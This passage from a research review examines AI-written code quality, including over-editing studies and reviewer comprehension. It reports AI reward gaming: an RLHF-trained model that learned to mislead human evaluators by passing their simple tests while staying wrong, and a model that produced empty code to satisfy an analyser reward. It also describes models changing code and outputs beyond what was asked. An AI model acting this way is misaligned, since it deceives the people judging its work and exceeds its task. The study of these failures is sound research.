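| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as best-of-four, but its marks were 0.17 to 0.54 points lower. Cognitive complexity, which neither technique was designed to reduce, was clearly lower with the loop for one model, clearly higher for another and about the same for the other two.

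On three of the four models, the judge gave the loop's code higher marks than a single draft. A developer who compared only those two versions could reasonably conclude that the warnings had improved readability. But best-of-four got higher marks than the loop with the same number of calls and no rewriting.

Kadam's experiment doesn't settle why a judge prefers code from best-of-four to code from the loop, since both techniques rely on warnings. One plausible reason is that best-of-four chooses among complete drafts, and a draft may have few warnings because the model used a simpler approach. The loop starts with the model's first approach and changes the places the analyser flags, which can remove the warnings without making the approach any simpler.

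The judge's marks need some caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was marking its own code in one row of the table. Kadam therefore added a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which gave the loop's code clearly lower marks than best-of-four's on three of the four models. Kadam and an engineer also rated a sample of 440 outputs by hand, although the engineer rated only 383 of them. Their ratings put the loop's code 0.14 points below best-of-four's, with a margin of error of about 0.26, so they found no clear difference and no evidence that the loop's code was better.

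Kadam generally gave higher ratings to code with fewer maintainability issues, with a correlation of −0.81 between ratings and issue counts across the whole sample. This makes warning counts a tempting target. But when the loop cut the count to half that of best-of-four, the ratings didn't rise, so removing warnings doesn't necessarily make code better.

The loop may also have made some code less correct. On HumanEval+, an older set of short programming problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 90.2% with the loop and 98.1% with best-of-four, even though every revision had to pass the example tests. But Kadam found no significant difference on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained. The newer problems are better evidence because the older ones may have been in the training data. Still, a loss of a few points on the newer problems might not have shown up as significant.

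Asking the model for better code in the first place helped even less. With one call each, an instruction to write high-quality code raised the number of issues per 1,000 lines by between 4.0 and 7.1 on all four models and barely changed the judge's marks. The code was also 9% to 14% longer. The judge's marks suggest that the instruction made little difference to readability, although the warnings alone would have suggested that it made the code worse.

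Using a stronger model made a clearer difference. Kadam tested first drafts from thirteen models and found that models that solved more contest problems tended to write code with fewer issues per 1,000 lines (correlation −0.96) and get higher marks from the judge (0.90). Claude Opus 5.5's first drafts even had slightly fewer issues than the best of four drafts from gpt-oss-120b. This is some reason to doubt that the poor results from gpt-4o-mini apply to today's models. But Kadam mostly measured how well models write new functions, and a model that writes clean code from scratch may still abstract too much when asked to tidy code that was already clear.

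### What builds up over many changes

A single edit can look harmless and still be one of a series that makes a function hard to follow. The original invoice function has two `if`s nested inside a loop and a cognitive complexity of 6. Suppose the shop asks an agent to ignore disputed invoices, and the agent nests a third `if` inside the other two. The next request exempts charities, and the one after that allows some customers a grace period. If the agent nests each condition inside the last, the score for *n* `if`s is

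(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) / 2

so it rises from 6 to 10, then 15, then 21. SonarSource's suggested limit is 15, so the first two changes produce no warning. Each diff adds one condition and indents a line, and a reviewer who looks only at the diff has little reason to object. By the third change, the function needs a rewrite that nobody has asked for.

*SlopCodeBench* tests for this kind of decline by having agents repeatedly extend their own solutions. It measures verbosity, roughly the share of redundant or duplicated code, and structural erosion, how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in its most complex functions. According to Kadam's summary, both rise in most series of extensions. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as code from 473 open-source Python projects. Agents told to write good code started with cleaner code, but its quality declined at the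 same rate.

Kadam also ran SlopCodeBench on the thirteen models and found much less erosion in the ones that were better at large programming tasks, with a correlation of −0.97. Better models therefore reduce the problem, but the correlation doesn't show that quality stops declining for any of them. As with the other automated measures, nobody has tested how much this erosion slows down someone changing the code.

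Studies of real projects have found similar trends. He, Miller and colleagues examined projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in these projects with the change over the same period in similar projects that did not adopt Cursor. This rules out factors that affect both groups equally, such as a general rise in software complexity. Kadam quotes their conclusion that development sped up only temporarily, while warnings and code complexity increased substantially and stayed higher. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, report that the study covered 807 adopting projects.

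That study compared whole projects, so it can't show which changes the AI wrote. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined changes individually, running SonarQube before and after 1,210 bug fixes that coding agents had written and Python projects had merged. Only 190 of the fixes, about 16%, introduced a new issue. The most common new issues were duplicated text strings, functions with high cognitive complexity and unused parameters.

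Some agents introduced considerably more issues than others, mostly because they made larger changes. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of issues by the number of changed lines, most of the differences disappeared. A team that wants fewer new warnings may therefore do better to ask for smaller fixes than to switch agents. The study had no comparable human fixes, so we can't tell from it whether agents introduce more issues than people do. Some of the added complexity was probably necessary, as it often is in a bug fix.

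Liu and colleagues studied many more changes, covering 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 projects. They ran analysers on the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, with 484,366 issues in total. Most were *code smells*, which are signs of poor maintainability rather than outright bugs or security problems.

The assistants also removed code smells, slightly more (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). This is good evidence against the idea that AI changes only add code smells. But the method favours the assistants a little. The study counted a new issue only if it was on a line that the commit had changed, but counted an old issue as fixed whenever it disappeared. An assistant that deleted a function would therefore get credit for fixing every warning in it. The assistants introduced more bugs and security problems than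 they fixed.

When Liu and colleagues checked the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the issues they could track remained. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different projects and tools, but it suggests that developers fix most issues early or not at all.

The most common issue was a catch-all exception handler, with 41,374 cases. Claude Code wrote one in ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages. The handler ignored every error while loading a page's details from a file, including errors unrelated to the file's contents, and somebody fixed it within hours.

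## Do models change more code than a bug requires?

Cynthia and colleagues found that coding agents that make larger changes tend to introduce more new warnings, but some of those changes may have had to be large. People rarely know the smallest change that would have fixed a bug in a real project.

### Bugs with a known smallest fix

For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) introduced bugs into 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with reference solutions and tests. They made one or two small changes to each function, such as turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list index by one or swapping `max` for `min`, and kept the broken function only if it failed its tests. Undoing these changes always repairs the function, so they used that as the smallest known fix. This fix changes a single token in half of the functions and never affects more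 than two lines.

Each model received a description of what the function should do, along with the broken code, and a request to fix it. For every answer that passed the tests, Zhu and colleagues calculated the *excess edit distance*:

1. Remove comments and formatting from the code and split it into tokens.
2. Count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens that turn the broken function into the model's version. Divide by the number of tokens in the longer of the two.
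3. Do the same for the smallest known fix, and subtract the result.

If *d* stands for the distance in step 2, the formula is

excess = *d*(model's version, broken function) − *d*(smallest fix, broken function)

A score of zero means that the model's edit was no larger than the smallest known fix. Here is an example using the invoice function, with a bug that makes it count invoices due today:

```diff
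+    if not invoices:
+        return 0
     total = 0
     for invoice in invoices:
-        if not invoice.paid and invoice.due <= today:
+        if not invoice.paid and invoice.due < today:
             total += 1
     return total
```

The body of the broken function has 25 tokens. The smallest fix replaces one of them, so its distance is 1/25 = 0.04. This edit replaces one token and inserts six, and the new body has 31 tokens, so its distance is 7/31 = 0.226. The excess is 0.226 − 0.04 = 0.186.

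The two new lines don't change the result for an empty list, because the loop would have counted nothing anyway. But if another part of the program passes `None` by mistake, the old function crashes and the new one reports that no invoices are overdue.

Zhu and colleagues also measured added cognitive complexity, the score of the model's version minus that of the smallest fix. In this example it is 1, because of the new `if`.

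### Sixty new lines for a one-line bug

One function in the study had an off-by-one error that a one-line change could fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its new code validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix and the rewrite pass the same five tests.

Some models changed more code than the bug required. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same function five times each. Among the models that passed the tests every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

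Across all 400 functions and 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195. For a function of average length, about 110 tokens, that means changing roughly 20 to 30 more tokens than necessary. These are the results for eight of the models, all of which wrote out some reasoning before they answered:

| Model | Passed the tests | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
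|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 |

In this table, the models that fixed more bugs mostly made smaller edits. But GPT-5.5, which passed 82.3% of the tasks, had four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7.

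Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tested some models both with and without it, and it slightly reduced the excess for most of them but made GPT-5.5's fixes more complex. With reasoning, Qwen 3.6 Plus made larger edits (0.145 versus 0.106 without it) but added much less complexity (0.05 versus 0.61).

Larger models didn't reliably avoid unnecessary changes either. In one family of models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

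### What the extra code does

To find out what models were adding, Zhu and colleagues looked at 530 repairs that passed the tests but had an excess of at least 0.5. These extreme cases were about 6% of the passing repairs that five models made on a larger set of broken functions. GPT-5.5 gave each repair one or more labels.

| Unnecessary change | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | Adding JSON parsing and checks for infinite numbers when one condition was wrong |
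| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writing a single JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Extra features | 23.6% | Adding average lines, a legend and a grid to a chart |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | Adding a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

The changed outputs are the most worrying. A program that reads one record per line would fail if it received a single array instead, even though the function that wrote the array had passed all its tests. Much smaller edits can also change what a function does. Among passing repairs with an excess above zero but no more than 0.1, 17.9% changed an output or side effect.

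The exact shares are less certain than the general pattern. GPT-5.5 had written 213 of the 530 repairs itself. Without those, the share with defensive checks falls to 53.0% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 69.7%. Five models that labelled a separate sample agreed only moderately on which repairs had changed outputs.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that models act as if asked for robust code, when the task was to restore what the programmer meant. A model can treat a wrong index as a sign that the whole function is unsafe. Of the six kinds of bug most associated with over-editing, errors in slice bounds, which select part of a list, had the highest pass rate (87.4%) but also the largest excess (0.353). So models also over-edit when fixing bugs they usually fix correctly.

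### Do people find smaller edits easier to review?

Three annotators, each with five to ten years of software development experience, compared 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same function and passed its tests, and the annotators didn't know which models had written them. For each pair, they chose which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code.

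| Measure | Agreed with the majority on ease of review | Agreed with the majority on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Added cognitive complexity | 72.7% | 69.2% |

These figures exclude pairs where the annotators had no majority preference or the measure gave a tie. Guessing would be right about half the time, so added complexity is only a moderately good guide. Excess edit distance did much better here than the older readability models did on rewritten code.

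A team can compare two patches that repair the same function without knowing the smallest fix. The formula subtracts the same amount from both, so the patch with the smaller ordinary edit distance also has the smaller excess.

The experiment was small, and the annotators were acquaintances of the researchers. Edit distance would probably be a worse guide if two patches were almost the same size. The annotators only said which patches they preferred, which doesn't show that they understood the smaller edits better.

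### Asking the model to keep the existing code

The original request ended with "Fix and complete my function." Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%.

The average pass rate also rose with the instruction, by 2.3 percentage points, from 81.5% to 83.7%. A likely explanation is that a model can't introduce a mistake into code it leaves alone.

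The models that over-edited most had the most room to improve. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, still about twice what Claude Opus 4.7 scored without it.

Stricter wording reduced the excess further. For Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the excess was 0.123 with the ordinary request and 0.074 with the instruction to keep existing code. It fell to 0.035 when the researchers asked for the smallest possible patch and 0.024 when they set a limit of three lines. The pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%. But no bug in the study needed more than two changed lines, so the three-line limit never ruled out the smallest fix, though it often would in a real project.

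Asking for minimal edits may also help less with larger tasks. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites earlier work on changes across whole repositories in which this instruction barely helped. Still, adding a sentence to a request takes almost no effort, and there is good evidence that it helps when the bug is in a single function.

### How many of the edited lines were necessary?

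Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, also put bugs into working programs, but they counted how many of the edited lines were necessary. Their main test has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each. For each bug, they take the correct program, replace the known fix with the model's edit for that bug, and run the tests. If the tests pass, the model gets credit for the lines that its fix needs, up to two more than the known fix. The score is

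precision = lines the fixes needed / all lines the model edited

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs. A model that fixes both but edits ten lines has a precision of 2/10, or 20%.

GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs, but its precision was only 39.7%, even though the researchers told it to make minimal edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on almost the same share, 75.7%, but its precision was 71.8%, a difference that a benchmark using only tests would have missed.

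The figure of about 40% is low partly because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. With those programs included, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 50.3%, so about half of its edited lines were still unnecessary. The models ranked in the same order on both sets. Experienced Python programmers also rated how well targeted the patches were, and their ratings correlated with precision at 0.72.

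When the models weren't told to make minimal edits, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision on a sample of the programs was below 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 40 percentage points. Letting models see the tests and error messages and try again, as coding agents do, raised their pass rates but didn't generally improve their precision. Even Claude Code reached only about 50% precision.

Newer models still over-edit. In *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed the tests on 86.1% of 1,205 programs from the benchmark, with a precision of 61.5%. Zhan and colleagues also gave models 1,512 programs that had no known bugs and asked them to debug the code. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly left the code unchanged only 48.0% of the time, and 9.3% of the programs failed their tests afterwards. The request may have encouraged the models to assume there was a bug, but people often ask for help when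 they only suspect one.

### Editing another model's code

Developers often use several models on the same project, so one model may have to edit code that another wrote. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. They collected real changes to functions written in Rust and had five models write their own versions of the original functions. Each model then tried to make those changes to every version.

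The four models with openly available weights made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. In one case, Olmo3 7B was editing a function written by Qwen3.5 and renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td` without being asked. The rename gives the reviewer another change to check, and the new name is less clear. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such pattern with its own code.

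The study doesn't show how much of the extra editing was unnecessary. The comparison included edits that failed their tests, so some of the larger ones may have been failed attempts at a difficult change. The models had also succeeded in writing different sets of functions, so the comparison was less even. The results make it plausible that some models rewrite unfamiliar code in their own style, but the study tested only small and medium-sized open models.

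Zhong and colleagues tried telling only one model, Olmo3 7B, to leave names, control flow and error handling alone, and it still changed more code than the bugs required. Its edits became slightly smaller on code written by three of the models and larger on code written by the other two. Training the model to make smaller edits worked better.

### Could the larger edits be improvements?

The smallest fix isn't always the best one, and a reviewer might welcome a larger rewrite that checks its inputs. To see how often large edits were justified, one annotator examined 100 of the high-excess repairs in Zhu and colleagues' study without knowing their scores. The annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary changes. This supports using edit distance as a warning sign, but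 a team that automatically rejected large repairs would also reject some reasonable ones.

Some of the extra edits correct mistakes. Chai and colleagues checked a sample of patches that passed the tests but had imperfect precision. Of these, 1.9% had lost points for fixing bugs in the benchmark's own solutions. In most of the sample, the model had changed code that was already correct.

Both studies mainly used small, local bugs that researchers had planted. The functions in Zhu and colleagues' study averaged only ten lines. A real bug may require changes in several files, and a user who asks for refactoring wants more than the smallest edit. The results show that models often change too much when a small fix would do, but not how often this happens in everyday work.

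Goel and colleagues studied larger tasks and newer models and got results more favourable to the agents. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They did the same with the developers' patches.

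On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. But 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation. In the code itself, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developers. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's.

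Many of the extra tests were useful. When Goel and colleagues planted bugs in the repaired code, the tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. The extra tests give a reviewer more to read, but also better evidence that the fix works.

The comparison with developers depends on the definition of a necessary block. Under a stricter check that also compared the code's behaviour with the developer's patch, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers instead of 2.3 points better. That check probably favours developers, because it uses their patch as the standard. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve adding features, agents and developers had about the same share of necessary code, but 58% of the agents' extra edits were code.

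Removing whole blocks can also miss over-editing inside a block. Suppose an agent rewrites the entire invoice function to change `<=` to `<`. Removing the rewrite brings the bug back, so the method counts all of it as necessary. Excess edit distance would detect the problem, but it requires a known smallest fix, which most of these larger tasks don't have.

Even when measured by removing blocks, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. Goel and colleagues ran extra checks on most of these blocks and found that 89% of those checked changed what the program did, for example by raising or hiding an error on certain inputs, so a reviewer can't safely skip them as harmless tidying.

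### Small patches can be obscure too

Suppose a bug makes the invoice function start counting at one instead of zero. The obvious fix is to change `total = 1` to `total = 0`, but a model could do this instead:

```diff
     total = 1
     for invoice in invoices:
         if not invoice.paid and invoice.due < today:
             total += 1
-    return total
+    return total - 1
```

This gives the right answer for every list of invoices. It adds no cognitive complexity, and its excess edit distance is 2/27 − 1/25 = 0.034, lower than the average for any model in the table above. But a reader has to work out why the count starts at one and why the last line subtracts one. If another programmer later changes the odd starting value to zero, the function will report one overdue invoice too few.

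## Do people miss more errors when code is harder to read?

A reader can struggle with a piece of code and still notice that it is wrong. To find out whether hard-to-read code makes people miss errors, researchers need programs that contain the same mistake and differ only in how clear they are. Here are two such versions of the invoice function:

```python
# clear
def count_overdue(invoices, today):
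    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not invoice.paid and invoice.due <= today:
            total += 1
    return total

# tangled
def count_overdue(invoices, today):
    total = len(invoices)
    for invoice in invoices:
        if invoice.paid:
            total -= 1
        elif invoice.due > today:
            total -= 1
    return total
```

Both versions wrongly count invoices due today as overdue, and they return the same result for every list, so they pass and fail the same tests. In the clear version, a reviewer can compare `due <= today` with the word "overdue". In the tangled version, the reviewer has to work out that the function starts with every invoice and removes the ones that don't count, then notice that it keeps those due today.

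Most people would probably miss the bug more often in the harder-to-read version. But awkward code can also make reviewers suspicious, so they may check it more closely than code that reads smoothly, and the answer isn't obvious without an experiment.

### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to showing that people miss more errors when code is harder to read, though it used a much weaker model than today's. The study examined whether *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only more convincing. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the first model's reward.

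The researchers tested this on reading questions and on programming. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a rating model, so they used a stand-in. In a pilot, evaluators had often judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the program's actual correctness and the verdicts.

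The problems came from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic tasks with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged whether programs for 250 problems were correct, and no student saw the same problem twice. The students didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after the reward training. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict.

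The training barely changed how often programs were correct, but the share that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Wen and colleagues made the comparison of wrong programs fair by using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on the programs from after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Nine of the ten still made more errors on those programs, although with so few people the average increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

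The researchers also trained a model with a reward for passing every test. Its programs became more correct, and the students' approval of wrong programs rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward led the students to make more mistakes.

### Was readability to blame?

Training changed the incorrect programs in several ways at once. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The later programs also had fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity.

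One problem was about ranges within a list of numbers. The original model put its logic in a helper called `check`, where students could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program used nested loops and `if`s with no helper. Students turned to testing it, and it passed every test they tried, but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. They rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3%.

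Wen and colleagues conclude that students relied on tests because they couldn't follow the code, and that the model had become good at passing those tests. The students' written explanations make this plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because anyone who judges programs by simple tests will approve one that passes them, whether or not its code is clear. The tangled style may be a by-product of the reward, since a program that handles easy inputs case by case needs more branches than one with a general method.

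Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on a stand-in for human approval can make people approve more wrong programs. The trained model's programs were also less readable, but the researchers did not vary readability separately, so they can't say how many of the evaluators' mistakes it caused. To find out, someone would have to rewrite the model's wrong programs clearly, without changing what they do, and give them to new evaluators.

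### Understanding code that an agent wrote

People who work with a coding agent may find errors harder to spot because they didn't write the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly gave half the students an agent that edited the files directly. The others got a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

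The agent users finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. But when the researchers took the files away and asked about the code, the agent users generally did worse:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
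| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The biggest gap was in recognising one's own code, which is easier for someone who typed it. Reviewers don't need to remember the code, because it is in front of them. The questions about a snippet's purpose and the effect of a change come closer to measuring legibility, because the students could see the snippet as they answered. Agent users were much worse at explaining the snippet's purpose but about as good at predicting the effect of a change.

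The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, this time all with the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. The estimated loss is less certain than the difference in comprehension, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not how well students understood their code.

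How people used the agent may also have mattered. The seven students who accepted its edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let edits through by sending the next request averaged 62%. The more careful group already knew more about web programming, so the extra care may not explain the whole difference.

### More comments, less understanding

Balepur and colleagues also found that, among the 27 agent users, students whose main JavaScript file had fewer lines, a smaller share of comments and a lower Halstead volume (a measure that grows with the number of tokens) tended to answer more questions about the code correctly.

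These correlations come from an exploratory analysis and could have other explanations. A student who understood the game well may have asked the agent for less code. A short file also has fewer names to remember, which would help students answer some of the questions even if the code were no clearer.

The result for comments is still surprising, because people often assume that more comments make code easier to read. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two patches for each of four security flaws in Java programs. The study analysed answers from 93 people, mostly students. When they explained their choices, they mentioned more or better comments in 7.8% of answers and less code in only 1.3%.

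A comment's value probably depends on what it adds. The comments in Fry and colleagues' experiment described what a patch had changed and probably helped readers, but a comment that repeats the next line of code only gives people more to read. In Balepur and colleagues' study, comments made up 13% of the lines in agent users' JavaScript files and 7% in chatbot users' files.

Some students found the agent's comments helpful. One wrote that "Comments made it easy to understand where to add new features", but added that the code as a whole was much harder to understand without fully reviewing it. Comments can therefore help people find where to make a change in code they don't understand. To find out whether comments also improve understanding, researchers would have to give people the same code with and without comments.

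### Catching errors in an agent's work

Those studies measured understanding and preference, while *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people missed errors. The researchers had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write short functions, and planted errors in some of the agent's code. Automatic checks caught some of these errors but missed the others, which the researchers call silent defects. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

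Participants readily noticed that something was wrong when a check failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A passing check can therefore leave people confident in faulty code, even after someone has told them not to rely on the check.

The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, but people also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they dealt with the defect, which fits with careful reading.

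Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Differences in legibility could be part of the reason, but some planted errors were also subtler than others, and Dissanayake and colleagues didn't compare clear and unclear versions of the same code.

Other recent experiments changed what reviewers saw but didn't count the errors they missed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 practitioners Python files with planted faults and labelled some of the code as written by a language model. The practitioners looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex. The researchers deliberately didn't score whether anyone found the faults. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which readers' eyes rested on code for less time when it had less nesting, but reading faster doesn't necessarily mean finding more errors.

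In Iannone and colleagues' experiment, people tended to choose the patch they felt they understood better. They rated how well they understood the way each patch removed the flaw on a five-point scale, and each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing that patch by about 2.5. The researchers had checked that all the patches worked, so this preference did no harm in the experiment. But the same preference could lead people to accept a wrong patch that is easy to follow.

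### Does the size of a change matter?

The most direct recent evidence on the size of code changes concerns AI reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that developers had found before or after merging the change. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs when counting only its five most important comments on each change. The agents missed bugs more often when the change was larger or when finding the bug required reasoning about code elsewhere in the project.

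People may have the same difficulties, but they read code differently, and large changes differ from small ones in ways that a statistical model may not capture. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) is more relevant to human reviewers because it cites controlled evidence that people report fewer false problems when a change is split into parts. That saves reviewers work, but it doesn't show that they miss fewer real errors.

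Giving reviewers more explanation may not help much with serious errors either. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones, and the reviews didn't save them time.

None of these experiments compared how many people noticed the same wrong change in a clear and an unclear form, or the same bug in a small and a large edit. There is good evidence that people miss many plausible errors in code from language models, often while highly confident. Clarity and edit size probably affect how many errors human reviewers miss, but this is largely untested.

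### Signs from real projects

Unclear code may also matter less than other burdens on reviewers. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study of how to design review tools, traces most of the mental load to agents that produce a lot of code and don't indicate which parts they are unsure about. Reviewers then feel they have to read every line. If so, making each line clearer would help less than producing fewer lines or pointing out the risky ones.

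Reviewing an agent's code seems to take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But the extra rounds could mean that the code was hard to understand, that it contained more errors, or that reviewers were more careful.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found no clear sign in company records that more errors are getting through. After merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week than after merging other pull requests. But they were also more likely to open pull requests for new features, which suggests they were simply busier. The rise in bug fixes was only 0.3 points larger than the rise in new-feature pull requests, a difference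 that could easily be chance (p = 0.78).

This is weak evidence that reviewers are catching the errors. The records couldn't show whether a later fix corrected a mistake in the earlier change, and they covered only fixes by the same author within 14 days. An error such as counting invoices due today as overdue could go unnoticed for much longer.

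## What happens when training rewards a clean report?

Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on a stand-in for human approval got better at winning approval but not at writing correct programs. A static analyser can also serve as a stand-in, and it is convenient for reinforcement learning because it takes even fewer resources to run and gives the same result every time for the same code.

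### Turning warnings into a reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained three small models this way, using a method they call REAL. For security, they wrote their own detectors for 18 kinds of weakness, most of which trace where data goes. For example, if a program puts a user's text straight into a database query, an attacker can type a command in place of a name, and the detector reports the path from the input to the query. They designed the detectors to miss as few weaknesses as possible, even at the risk of more false alarms.

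For maintainability, they used MyPy, which checks the types in Python code. They give an example much like this one:

```python
def foo(T: str, from_scale: str, to_scale: str):
    if from_scale == "C" and to_scale == "F":
        return (T * 9/5) + 32
```

MyPy reports that the function doesn't declare what type it returns, and that the code tries to divide a string by a number. The right fix is to declare the temperature `T` as a `float` and add the return type. But Python has a type called `Any` that works much like TypeScript's `any`, and this edit normally clears both warnings too:

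```diff
-def foo(T: str, from_scale: str, to_scale: str):
+def foo(T: Any, from_scale: str, to_scale: str) -> Any:
```

The new first line removes a false statement about `T` but otherwise gives a reader less information than the old one. MyPy also accepts `foo` as the name of a temperature converter. Type checking covers a useful but small part of maintainability, and it doesn't check names, comments or nesting.

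REAL's quality reward is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, so a program with one missing annotation gets the same reward as a program with ten.

### Why an empty file wins

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for code quality, and it learned to produce empty code or comments. These scored well because an analyser finds no faults in a program that does nothing, just as GenProg's empty list had nothing out of order.

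Suppose a model writes clean code in 20% of its attempts, and its programs pass 90% of their tests on average. If the reward is 1 for clean code and 0 otherwise, regardless of test results, a genuine attempt earns 0.2 on average, while an empty file always earns 1. Training will favour the empty file once the model happens to produce one.

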